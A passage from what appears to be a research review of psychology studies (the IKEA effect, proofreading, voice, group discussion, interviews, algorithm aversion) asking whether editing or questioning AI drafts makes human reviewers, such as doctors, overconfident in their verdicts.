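In the first experiment, 52 people at an American university either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected an identical ready-made one. Each person then bid on their box. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price. A bid therefore determined whether people bought the box but not what they paid, so they did best by bidding what it was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average, 63% more than the $0.48 non-builders bid. Builders also liked their box more, rating it 3.81 out of 7, compared with 2.50 for non-builders. Nobody could customise the boxes, so builders can't have liked theirs more because they had tailored it to their taste.

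The origami experiment had 106 participants. Some folded a crane or a frog from an instruction sheet and bid $0.23 on average to keep it. Others, who didn't know who had folded these pieces, bid $0.05 for them. Another group bid $0.27 for cranes and frogs folded by two research assistants with long experience of origami. Norton and colleagues conclude that the builders saw their amateur work as similar in value to experts' work. But the builders never bid on the experts' pieces, and they might have offered more than $0.27 for one.

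A small follow-up comes closer to measuring a mistaken belief. Fourteen students folded cranes, bid $0.19 on average for their own, and guessed that the average student at their university would bid $0.21. Outsiders in the main experiment had bid only a quarter of that for similar work. These students therefore probably overestimated how much others would like their cranes, which is different from thinking a badly folded crane is well folded.

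In the Lego experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with sets of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received a finished set, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. Everyone bid on both their own set and their partner's, and the higher bidder for each set paid their bid for it.

| Condition | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a finished set | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
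| Built the set | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built it and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the students who had built a set and left it assembled bid reliably more for their own set than for their partner's. Norton and colleagues use this result to argue against two simpler explanations, that people value things more the longer they handle them and that people value things more because they already own them (the endowment effect). The students who took their sets apart had spent more time with the pieces, yet they bid less.

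In the last experiment, 39 people worked on a storage box, and some had to stop two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46 on average for their box, while those stopped early bid $0.59. Norton and colleagues conclude that labour makes people value a product more only when they complete it successfully, because completing a task makes them feel competent.

This conclusion is less secure than the basic effect. People who had to stop early were bidding on an unfinished box, and those who dismantled their Lego were bidding on a pile of bricks. Both could easily have finished or rebuilt the product, but they may still have wanted it less. The average bids also vary a lot between these small samples. Builders of a similar box bid about half as much in the first experiment. If completion does matter, reviewers should become more attached to the drafts they finish editing and send than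 to those they abandon halfway. That would be unfortunate, because the drafts they send are the ones that can do harm.

### How large the effect is and what causes it

Later studies have mostly found the effect too. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 45 studies of how people value what they make and found an average effect of 0.57 standard deviations, which means the average builder values the product more than about 72% of non-builders do. Pelled also found signs that researchers had left weak results unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.38 standard deviations and the 72% to about 65%.

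Among digital products, the effect was 0.63 for those that people customised and 0.29 for those that they only assembled, and the second figure was not reliably different from zero. Editing a draft is more like customising than assembling, but the difference between the two figures narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that reviewers who edit would show a large effect.

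Psychologists have proposed three main causes of the IKEA effect. The oldest is effort justification, in which people persuade themselves that something was worth the effort they put in. Pelled describes a 1959 experiment by Aronson and Mills in which women went through initiations of varying severity before joining a dull discussion group. Those who had the most embarrassing initiation rated the group most highly. Another possible cause is felt competence, in which people value something more because they are proud of having made it. Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012) examined this explanation in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*.

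The remaining candidate is psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is "mine" whoever legally owns it. According to *Owning what one did not make*, a paper on creative work with AI, this feeling grows when people control a thing, know it intimately and put something of themselves into it. People can therefore feel that they own work they specified, selected or edited, as long as their decisions meaningfully shaped it.

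Effort alone is the weakest explanation for the evidence. The students who took their Lego apart had worked the most. *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, a study of British and Indian children, also cites earlier work in which children did not value their creations more when they had put in more effort.

The ownership explanation has better support. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) reproduced the higher willingness to pay and traced it to feelings of ownership. Pelled found that the effect on value was larger in studies where making the product had raised feelings of ownership more. Feelings of competence and pride did not predict the size of the effect in the same way, but only four studies had measured them. Pelled's comparison can't show that ownership makes people value things more, because the studies differed in many other ways. Marsh and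 colleagues, however, concluded from a 2018 study of children aged three to six that ownership was probably not the main cause.

People may value something more just because they believe they made it. *How beliefs about self-creation inflate value in the human brain* considers the possibility that people add the extra value afterwards, in which case a false belief would add as much as a true one. This could matter for AI drafts, because the people who wrote with AI suggestions in Bhat and colleagues' study did not notice how the suggestions influenced them. A doctor who later mistakes the model's sentence for her own could become attached to it.

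Effort, ownership and felt competence would affect reviewers differently. If effort causes the attachment, long editing sessions should produce the most, but if ownership does, a few decisive changes might be enough. Only felt competence concerns people's view of their own abilities, so it is the most likely of the three to raise a reviewer's confidence in her verdict as well as her liking for the draft.

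### Finding errors in one's own work

A person can love a crooked paper crane and still know that it is crooked. Attachment would make reviewers miss errors only if it made them look less carefully or demand stronger evidence before flagging anything. One way this might happen is through the effort heuristic, people's habit of treating effort as a sign of quality. *Owning what one did not make* distinguishes this habit from ownership and notes that people rely on it especially when quality is hard to judge. A doctor who can't easily check a reply might take the ten minutes she spent on it as a sign that it is right.

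Research on proofreading tests more directly whether people miss errors in their own work. In *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993), students spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life and, 20 minutes later, looked for errors such as "student like" for "student life". They found fewer errors in their own essays than in unfamiliar essays by other students. But they found more errors in another student's essay if they had first read an error-free version of it. After a second experiment with a two-week delay, Daneman and Stainton attributed the difficulty of proofreading one's own essay to extreme familiarity with it rather than to having written it.

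So some familiarity helped and too much hurt. This suggests that editing a draft might help a doctor, who after a few minutes knows it less well than a student knows an essay she has just written. But the students had previewed a correct version, so a later error would have stood out, while the doctor becomes familiar with a draft that already contains the wrong dose.

Other studies of familiarity conflict. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* reviews some in which reading a passage beforehand made proofreading faster and more accurate, and another in which it made people miss more errors. Typing out a passage helped people notice misspellings in it, but writing their own essay from its contents did not. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a target letter in an essay they had written and in one by somebody else,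 and they missed fewer letters in their own. But searching for a letter is quite different from checking a claim, and spotting misspellings is a poor test of whether someone would notice a wrong dose that is spelled correctly.

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that comes closer to checking content. The researchers gave 174 people five logic problems. People answered each one quickly, then wrote an argument for their answer and could change it. They then saw each problem again with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant. For one problem, the researchers secretly presented people's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as their own.

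About half the participants (54%) did not notice the switch. While writing their arguments, these people had changed 20% of their wrong answers to this problem and 24% of their right ones. When they thought the same arguments came from somebody else, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right answers. If each change or rejection counts as flagging an answer as wrong, d′ was about −0.1 when people justified their own answers and 0.7 when they judged the arguments as somebody else's. The criterion c fell from about 0.8 to −0.2, so they became much readier to object as well as better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An earlier experiment with 237 people found similar rejection rates, 66% for wrong answers and 41% for right ones.

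Authorship may not be the whole explanation. Trouche and colleagues attribute the difference to agreement, arguing that people examine an argument closely when they reject its conclusion, whoever wrote it. The switch also gave useful information to people who had answered wrongly, because they now saw the right answer presented as their own and could keep it by doing nothing. A general tendency to keep the displayed answer would explain many rejections, but people also rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for right ones, so they must have recognised something about the answers or the arguments.

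If this result carries over to AI drafts, a doctor should check a draft better while she still regards it as somebody else's, as she does at first because the model wrote it. Editing could gradually make her its author, and she might then stop examining sentences she would have questioned on a first reading. Trouche and colleagues did not ask people how sure they were, so the experiment does not show whether those who wrote wrong answers were also more confident.

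*Metacognition and proofreading* (2019) found that younger and older adults were both overconfident about their performance when they looked for errors in passages they had not written. Overconfidence alone would therefore not show that editing caused it.

### Work made jointly with AI

Whether editing makes people feel like the author depends partly on what it is compared with. Compared with no effort, human effort seems to raise the value of AI-assisted work, much as it does for a storage box. Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann (2024), in *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI*, found that 174 people in Germany valued AI-generated images more when more human work had gone into creating them with the AI.

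Nemeth and Czuprak (2025), in *The IKEA effect in human-AI collaboration*, found the effect for text in a randomised trial. People who created a text with ChatGPT preferred the result and would pay more for it. They were also more satisfied with ChatGPT, so making something with a model may improve people's opinion of the model too. Earlier studies had not found the effect for generated text. Nemeth and Czuprak succeeded by including every factor known to help trigger it, so it is unclear how much of the effect ordinary editing would produce.

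In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), people scored AI-generated images from 0 to 10. Those who had created an image scored it 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than two groups of other people. This is clear evidence that people can overrate work they made with AI, at least by other people's standards. However, the scores were also used to choose who won a cash award, which may have encouraged creators to inflate their own. An image's quality also can't be checked against a correct answer the way a dose can.

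People feel less ownership of a text when AI helps them write it than when they write it alone. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), assistance lowered ownership ratings by 0.85 to 1.03 points, while the judged quality of the text stayed about the same. Perceived workload also fell, by roughly 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) likewise reports that using AI in creative work reduces people's love for the work and their sense that it is authentic. In oversight, though, the alternative to editing a draft is usually reading it and giving a verdict, not writing alone. A reviewer who edits could well feel more ownership than one who only reads, even if both feel less than an author would.

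Some kinds of editing may create little sense of ownership. *PeerPen* (2026) describes people using AI to write supportive messages to others with mental health problems. When they edited text the system had supplied, several called themselves proofreaders, not authors. One would have preferred to write first and have the AI refine the text. People felt more ownership when the intent of the message was theirs and they controlled where the AI contributed. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) cites related findings that people feel more ownership when their input is more substantial or detailed. If so, doctors who correct an occasional phrase in a model's reply may never become attached enough to it for the IKEA effect to matter.

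Feeling more ownership of work does not mean the work is better, either. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared several ways of developing ideas with a language model. People felt more ownership when they led the process than when the model did. The gap between one human-led mode and a mode in which the model led over several rounds was very large, at 1.33 standard deviations. Yet people using that model-led mode produced ideas that were 0.39 standard deviations better than a control group's.

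It is less clear how adapting a model's text to the user affects ownership. In *Who Owns the Text?*, adapting suggestions to a writer's style restored 0.43 points of ownership, and writers used slightly more of the AI's text. But *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalised AI undermines people's ownership of what they write. The increased use of AI text in the first study is the more worrying result for oversight, because a reviewer might let more errors through when a draft sounds like her own writing.

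People value things more when they have made them, and they tend to feel more ownership of AI-assisted work when they contribute more to it. They also sometimes check their own essays and arguments less well than other people's. Researchers have mostly tested these effects in separate experiments, so the claim that editing an AI draft makes reviewers miss its errors because they feel they own it is still inferred by analogy.

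Testing the missing link will be difficult because catching errors can itself create ownership. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a survey, some people said that rejecting bad AI outputs had helped them feel that the work was theirs, because it showed them what they wanted instead. Reviewers who feel strong ownership may therefore be the ones who caught the most errors. However, only 42% of respondents were sure that they could have done their high-ownership task without AI, compared with 63% for their low-ownership task. People can evidently feel that work is theirs when they could not have produced it alone, and they may also lack the knowledge to spot the model's errors in such work.

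## Being heard and asking questions in human decisions

People can also have a say without picking or making anything. When they can tell a decision-maker what they think, before or after the decision, they tend to judge the decision fairer, which is called the voice effect. People who discuss a question with someone before answering it themselves tend to become more confident in their answer.

The two effects are easy to confuse because both come from talking. A doctor who tells her hospital what she thinks of its drafting tool may see the hospital's decision to keep it as fairer, without becoming more confident in any verdict of her own. A doctor who asks a colleague about one draft may become more confident in her own verdict that the draft is safe.

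### Control over the process and control over the decision

Research on voice began with courts. In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control that a party to a dispute might have. Process control is influence over the information that the decision-maker considers, and decision control is influence over the verdict. A litigant who presents her own evidence has process control but leaves the decision to the judge, while neighbours who settle out of court have both.

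Thibaut and Walker found that people consider a procedure fairer when it gives them process control, even if somebody else makes the decision. They attributed this to self-interest, reasoning that people value process control because they expect it to get them the outcome they want (as recounted in Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014, *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*).

Most overseers have decision control. For example, a doctor who can edit or reject a draft determines what the patient receives. A reviewer whose comments a developer may ignore has only process control. The research on voice applies most directly to such reviewers and to people who give a model feedback without knowing whether it will change anything.

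In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether self-interest fully explains why people judge a procedure fairer when they have a say. Students worked on a task for which the experimenter set a goal. Some could give their views before the experimenter set the goal, some only after the experimenter announced it, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the goal still judged the procedure fairer than those who never spoke.

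A common explanation is that an invitation to speak shows people that the group and its authorities respect them. The experiment doesn't fully rule out self-interest because, as Hildreth and colleagues note, people who speak after a decision often think they may still influence it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to state a view predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but using it did not. A comment box could therefore make a review process seem fairer to reviewers even if they never use it.

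Giving people a say can also backfire. Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that people who had objected to an unfair outcome and got it anyway could be more resentful than people who had no say, especially if they learned that others also thought it unfair. Folger called this the frustration effect. In experiments by Kees van den Bos and colleagues, among people who expected no say, those who got one judged the procedure less fair than those who did not.

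Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, reviewed 45 samples and found that fair procedures usually matter most to people when the outcome is bad. The frustration effect seems to be an exception, because a hearing normally softens a disappointment but probably stops doing so once people have good reason to think it was a pretence. They also cite evidence that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on whether the outcome is fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on whether the procedure is. Giving reviewers a voice might therefore increase their trust in the organisation that runs the system more than their satisfaction with any one output.

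### Voice and the expectation of winning

Fairness and trust are different from confidence, and for decades nobody had directly tested whether having a say makes people expect a better outcome. Hildreth and colleagues tested this with a creativity contest. They gave 129 students five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then spent four minutes explaining why a judge should rate their ideas as more creative than other people's. The rest learned that the experimenters were skipping this step, and wrote about their home towns instead.

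Half the contestants win regardless of what they write, so letting everyone plead their case cannot raise the average chance of winning. But students who could plead their case expected to do better than those who could not, by about 0.6 standard deviations on a six-question index. They also rated the procedure slightly fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale.

A second experiment with 355 people added a group that heard nothing about voice. People with a voice again had higher expectations than the others, by about half a standard deviation. Hildreth and colleagues' explanation is that people fail to notice that others share their advantage. They cite an earlier study in which people put their chance of beating a fellow student at 70% in a quiz on television sitcoms and at 6% in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, although each topic is equally easy or hard for both players.

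Higher expectations did not explain why people with a voice thought the contest was fairer. In the first experiment, ratings of expectations and fairness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. Feeling respected by the experimenter was a better explanation in the second experiment, but only when people with a voice were compared with those who knew they had missed out on one. Voice therefore seems to raise expectations and perceived fairness separately, so we can learn little about reviewers' confidence from a survey showing that they think a process is fair.

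This is the closest the research on voice comes to the claim about overseers, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. The researchers combined the students' stated chances of winning with other ratings, so the results show that expectations rose but not whether they rose above the true 50%. The students with a voice had also just spent four minutes arguing that their own ideas were good, so they may have persuaded themselves, in which case being heard did not raise their expectations. An experimenter could test this by having another group write the same argument and then discarding it unread.

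### Explaining a choice to others

Heath and Gonzalez (1995), in *Interaction with others increases decision confidence*, give good reasons to take self-persuasion seriously. In their experiments, people consulted others and then made a final decision alone, like a reviewer who asks colleagues about an output but signs it off herself. If people do this to collect information, as seems natural, they should end up more accurate, or at least become less sure when they hear good arguments against their view.

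In two studies, people predicted the results of sports events. Talking to others made them more confident but no more accurate. It also did not reliably improve their calibration or their resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. These results fit the strong version of the claim, in which confidence rises and accuracy stays the same.

Heath and Gonzalez also used dilemmas about how much risk to take, which have no right answers but show how people respond to disagreement. People again became more confident after talking. Even when everyone they spoke to disagreed with them, they often kept their choice and were no less sure of it.

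Their explanation is "rationale construction". People have to explain a choice to discuss it, and explaining it makes it seem better founded. In a third study, which they call a preliminary test, people built a case for their position without talking to anyone, and their confidence rose as it had after a conversation. Experiments on two-choice questions fit this account. People's confidence matched their accuracy better after they wrote down a reason against their answer, but writing down a reason in favour did not help.

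If this is right, a hospital that asks doctors to justify each approval in writing could make them more confident without making them better at finding wrong doses. A doctor would naturally list what is right with the draft, since those are her reasons for approving it. But conversation with an AI model may work differently. Dolan (2025), in *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, reports a study in which people were less confident in their perceptual judgments when they thought their partner was a machine.

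### When discussion improves accuracy

Discussion does help in some tasks. In *Two to Tango*, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) had pairs of people estimate quantities in four rounds. Each person first estimated alone, then revised that estimate after seeing their partner's. Next, the pair had to agree on a joint estimate, and finally each person could give any answer they liked.

In the first of four studies, 66 business students in Israel estimated nine statistics, such as how much an average family spends on food. Their initial answers were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.4. Seeing a partner's estimate reduced this to 2.1, about as much as averaging the two estimates would have, and agreeing on a joint answer reduced it to just under 2. On average, the students moved only 30% of the way towards their partner's estimate. They were least willing to move when the two estimates were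 far apart, which is when the truth is most likely to lie between them. The 76 students in a second study were similarly reluctant to move, and their revised estimates improved only about two-thirds as much as they would have with averaging.

Half of the pairs agreed on their joint answers by talking, and the other half by passing written numbers back and forth. Talking produced more accurate answers, and the advantage came from cases in which both partners had guessed too high or both too low. Averaging helps little in those cases, so the pair has to work out whose estimate is closer, and pairs who talked managed this to some extent. When people who had talked gave their final answers alone, they were still more accurate than before the discussion.

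Talking did not help when both partners had the same bias. In another of the studies, 18 competitive ballroom couples, who had danced together for 6.6 years on average, watched a video of their own waltz and guessed how expert judges would score it out of 100. The judges' average was 29.5. The dancers expected 50.6 before discussing it and 51.4 afterwards, and their average error was 23.2 points both times. Discussion would likewise not help two doctors who had learned the same outdated dose.

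The last study compared asking questions with giving reasons. It had 122 people estimate how many of their peers held certain political views. Before revising their estimates, they wrote either three questions about their partner's reasoning or three reasons for their own estimates, and the partners exchanged what they had written. The questions went unanswered at that stage, so people who received reasons had more information. Yet those who asked questions were more willing to move at least halfway towards their partner's estimate, and better at doing so when that estimate was closer to the truth. Joint estimates then improved after a discussion only among people who had asked questions.

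The questioners' clear gain came after the pairs had talked, when partners may have answered some of the questions. Before anyone had answered a question, the questioners' average improvement was not reliably larger than the explainers', so the results don't show that asking questions makes people more accurate even without answers. The study also had no group that neither asked questions nor explained, so the difference could mean that explaining did harm. Minson and colleagues suspect this because discussion had helped the business students, who had not written out reasons first. It would fit Heath and Gonzalez's account, in which people who explain themselves become harder to persuade.

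Two differences between the experiments help reconcile their results. Minson and colleagues required people to agree on an answer, so they could not simply ignore each other, as Heath and Gonzalez's participants could. The tasks also differed, because people who guess 100 and 200 can settle on a number in between, which is impossible when they pick different teams to win. Judging a reply safe or unsafe is more like picking a team, so a reviewer has more to gain from a partner's answer when estimating a quantity, such as the number of errors in a long report.

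Even when pairs are more accurate, they may become too sure of themselves. *The Cost of Collaboration* (Minson and Mueller, 2012) found that people who make a judgment together pay less attention to outside opinions than people who make it alone. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, pairs in the 252-person experiment were more confident than individuals and began with more accurate estimates. That difference in accuracy disappeared once everyone could revise their estimates after seeing those of others. The pairs would have done significantly better if they had moved further toward the outside estimates.

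Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013), in *Groups weight outside information less than individuals do because they should*, object that this lower weighting is partly rational. For example, if everyone's errors are independent and equally large, an individual who learns one other person's estimate should move halfway towards it, but a pair whose estimate averages two people's should move only a third of the way. So a pair that moves less than an individual isn't necessarily overconfident, though it has still moved too little if moving further would have made it more accurate.

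Trusting the more confident partner is not a safe rule either. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never met and took the more confident partner's answer to each question. This usually gave better results than relying on one person. But confidence follows how common an answer is rather than whether it is right, so on questions that most people get wrong, the more confident partner is usually wrong. If a wrong dose looks normal to most doctors, the more confident of two doctors will probably be the one who missed the error. In *Collective decision making reduces metacognitive control and increases error rates*, Blanchard, Jackson and Kleitman (2020) found that people made more errors when they decided in pairs, particularly if they were already overconfident.

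### Interviews with random answers

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer has more control over the conversation than someone discussing a question with a partner, because she can ask each candidate whatever she likes. Employers and universities rely heavily on these interviews, although the interviews predict performance poorly. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes a medical school in Houston that had to admit 50 more students in 1979 after the state legislature intervened. The school had first rejected these applicants largely because of their interviews, but by the end of their training and a further year of practice, they had done as well as the students it had preferred.

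Dana and colleagues asked 76 students to interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grade average for one semester. They gave the interviewers the student's previous grade average and told them it was the best statistical predictor. Most interviewers then predicted the grade average of a student they had not interviewed, using only background information and previous grades.

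Some interviewers could ask anything, while others could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. For half of the restricted interviewers, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random midway through, saying yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. None of the interviews broke down.

| Type of interview | Correlation between predicted and actual grades | "I got information that was valuable" (1–4) |
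|---|---|---|
| Any question, honest answers | 0.29 | 3.12 |
| Two-option questions, honest answers | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Two-option questions, random answers after the break | 0.42 | 3.31 |

A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. The differences between the three groups are small enough to be chance, so random answers probably did not improve anyone's predictions. But they did not make the interviewers less accurate or less satisfied with what they had learned. Across all three groups the correlation was 0.31. It was 0.61 when the same people predicted the grades of a student they had not met, and repeating the previous grade average would have given 0.65.

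Dana and colleagues propose two causes. One is dilution, in which irrelevant details lead people to give less weight to good evidence. The other is sensemaking, people's ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent story. They describe a job candidate who impressed a panel by staying calm although she had arrived 25 minutes late. Somebody had told her the wrong time and she thought she was early, but no one on the panel asked a question that would have revealed this.

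Asking their own questions could make interviewers more prone to sensemaking, since they can keep asking until the answers fit. To test this, the researchers had 64 other students watch recorded interviews in which the answers were either honest or random throughout. These students also found the random interviews as informative as the honest ones, rating them 3.75 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. So people can make sense of random answers even when they don't ask the questions themselves.

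The watchers' predictions were about as accurate as the interviewers', with a correlation of 0.28. Unlike the interviewers, they did no better without an interview (0.26). But the two experiments differ mainly in how well people predicted without an interview, and students' previous grades were a weaker guide in the second. Each experiment also used only seven or eight grade averages. The results are therefore only weak evidence that conducting an interview does harm and watching one does not. Randomly assigning people to conduct an interview or to watch that same interview would have better tested whether asking the questions adds to the harm.

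The watchers also did a task close to a reviewer's job. Dana and colleagues told them that half of the recordings contained random answers and asked which kind they had seen. They identified 13 of the 32 random interviews and wrongly called three of the 32 honest ones random. Their d′ was about 1.1, so they could tell random interviews from honest ones fairly well. But their criterion c was about 0.8, and the best value would have been 0 if both mistakes were equally bad. They missed the other 19 random interviews mostly because they demanded too much evidence before calling an interview random.

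In a final survey, 169 students read a description of the first experiment and ranked the types of interview by how much they would help in making an accurate prediction. Although they knew what the random interviews involved, 57% ranked a random interview above no interview.

These experiments collected ratings of how useful an interview was, not of confidence, so they cannot show how overconfident the interviewers were. A later study by Kausel and colleagues did measure confidence. According to Scientific American, hiring managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to pick the better one. All of them saw scores for intelligence and conscientiousness, and some also saw interview scores. Those who saw the interview scores were more overconfident. They had not asked any questions, so the cause must have been the extra information and not a feeling of control.

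People who question an AI before judging its answer may find the exchange useful whatever the quality of the replies. A doctor who asks a model why it chose a dose, and gets a fluent explanation, might give less weight to the one line in the patient's record that rules the dose out. But checking a dose differs from predicting grades, because a single good question might expose an error in the dose, while the interviewers were unlikely to learn much beyond what the previous grades showed, whatever they asked.

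### Who has a claim to be heard

Some people would reply that accuracy is the wrong test. They would say we should let people speak about decisions that affect them out of respect, even if nothing they said ever improved a decision. For example, a defendant may address the court before sentencing, although judges have often made up their minds by then. Few people would abolish this practice if a study found that it made sentences no more accurate.

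The experiments on voice support part of this reply. Being heard after a decision still makes the decision seem fairer to people, which suggests that they care about more than getting their way. But the claim that anyone owes them a hearing is a moral one, and the fact that they feel respected does not establish it. The feeling can also be mistaken. An authority that invites comments only to make people accept a decision may make the procedure seem fair while treating them with contempt.

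The reply is strongest for people who have to live with the decision. A patient whose hospital uses AI to plan her treatment has a claim to be heard, because it is her body and she bears the consequences. Hearing her may also improve the decision, because she may know something the hospital does not, such as how she reacted to a drug years ago.

The doctor who checks the plan is in a different position, because the hospital asks for her judgment to protect the patient, who suffers most of the harm if she misses an error. Suppose letting her edit each plan makes her feel respected but leads her to miss more wrong doses than she would by only reading it. The patient could reasonably object to letting her edit. When people's job is to find errors, the decision to give them a say in each verdict should therefore depend mainly on how it affects the errors they find.

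Reviewers do have interests of their own. If a hospital will blame the doctor for a wrong dose, it should listen to her about how many drafts she has to check in an hour and what information she gets with them. She may well know best which conditions make errors easy to miss. But her claim to be heard is about her work and how the hospital organises it, so the hospital can meet it by consulting her and changing the workload, without adding a question box or an editing step to every draft.

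## Adjusting an algorithm's forecast

Unlike most studies of voice, forecasting experiments have a right answer to score people against, so they can show whether letting people change an algorithm's output makes the final answer better or worse. Researchers designed the best-known of these experiments to find ways to overcome algorithm aversion.

Reluctance to use imperfect algorithms leads to worse forecasts, because algorithms have long predicted better than people in fields such as medical diagnosis, academic performance and consumer demand. Yet only 31% of 183 clinical psychologists surveyed used algorithms for clinical predictions, according to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016). In an earlier study, the same researchers found that most people would rely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance. After seeing it make forecasts, people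 were much more likely to prefer a human's, even if they had seen the human make larger errors. One explanation, which Einhorn proposed in 1986, is that people expect an algorithm to err sometimes but believe a human could get everything right.

People still show algorithm aversion. In an aeroplane-identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US military academy at West Point both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Each group rejected correct advice about 45% of the time.

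### Small adjustments to a statistical model

Dietvorst and colleagues thought people might accept an imperfect algorithm if they could step in when they suspected a mistake. In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a national maths test. For each student, they saw nine facts, such as favourite subject, family background and how many friends were not going to college. They could also use forecasts from a statistical model based on the same nine facts. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if the forecasts that counted as theirs, whether their own or the model's, were off by five percentiles or less on average. The bonus fell by $1 for each further five percentiles of error, so an average error above 25 earned nothing.

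Three of the four groups had to decide at the start whether to use the model or rely entirely on their own forecasts. If they chose the model, one group had to accept its forecasts unchanged, another could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and the third could change 10 of the 20 by any amount. The fourth group didn't have to choose, and saw the model's forecast for every student and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

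A second experiment, run online with 816 people and a maximum bonus of $0.50, varied how far people could adjust the forecasts. The table shows the share of people who chose the model in each experiment.

| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% | – |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
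| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts made them much more likely to choose it, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. Two percentiles is very little when the model is typically off by 17.5, yet almost as many people chose the model with that limit as with a limit of 10. Those who chose it didn't use all the freedom they had, moving its forecasts by an average of 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5, and 1.3 when it was 2. Their choice doesn't necessarily reflect an illusion of control, since nobody asked them how much they thought two percentiles would help.

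In both experiments, people who could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than people who could not. They did better because more of them used the model. Their own forecasting was no better, and the largest errors came mostly from people who had declined to use the model. In the laboratory, people who could use the forecasts freely also did better than those who had to take or leave them. They saw each forecast before making their own and probably anchored on it, since their answers were on average only 8 percentiles from the model's. The take-it-or-leave-it group made their forecasts without seeing the model's, and their answers were 19 percentiles away.

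Giving people a small say therefore raised both acceptance and accuracy. It doesn't seem to have raised confidence, because the researchers found no notable differences between the groups in how confident people were in their own forecasts or the model's. The claim about overseers predicts the reverse, that confidence would rise more than accuracy.

The effect may not be specific to algorithms either. In a further study, letting people adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

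### Satisfaction when nobody can refuse the model

The third experiment, with 818 people online, separates the effect of adjusting the model's forecasts from the effect of using the model more. Everyone had to use the model for the first 10 forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned people to use its forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. Before learning how they had done, people rated on five-point scales how satisfied they were with this method and how confident they were that it had performed well.

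Judging from the reported test statistics, being able to edit raised satisfaction by a little over half a standard deviation but confidence by only 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations, which could be chance. Again, people with limited freedom to edit were about as satisfied as people with full freedom. But now that everyone was using the model, being able to edit no longer improved accuracy. People who could edit freely made reliably larger errors than people who couldn't edit, by about 0.2 standard deviations. People with the 10-percentile limit fell in between and were not reliably less accurate than people who couldn't edit.

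This comparison is closer to an overseer's situation than the first two. A hospital that has already adopted a drafting tool does not need to persuade its doctors to choose it, so letting them edit the drafts improves the replies only if their edits are good. On this evidence, editing would raise the doctors' satisfaction more than their confidence, and might make the replies worse. The confidence rating is also an imperfect guide, because it covered the method as a whole and so partly measured trust in the model.

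People who had been able to edit the model's forecasts thought better of the model relative to themselves. Given a choice of methods for 10 more forecasts, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to edit. However, the people who could not edit had made no forecasts, so they had not learned how hard the task was. That alone might explain why they put more faith in their own judgement.

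An earlier version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that when people learned their average error, only those who could not edit the algorithm's forecasts became reliably less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate than the others'. Being able to edit apparently made people's satisfaction less sensitive to bad news. This could keep a forecaster from abandoning a good model after one mistake, but an overseer who stays satisfied with a bad model may keep approving its errors.

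The same version includes an experiment in which 1,040 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 47% chose the model. Letting people change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount raised that share to 77%, but their average accuracy was no better, partly because they made large changes to the forecasts they altered. People who could adjust every forecast by up to five ranks chose the model about as often (75%) but changed its forecasts much less.

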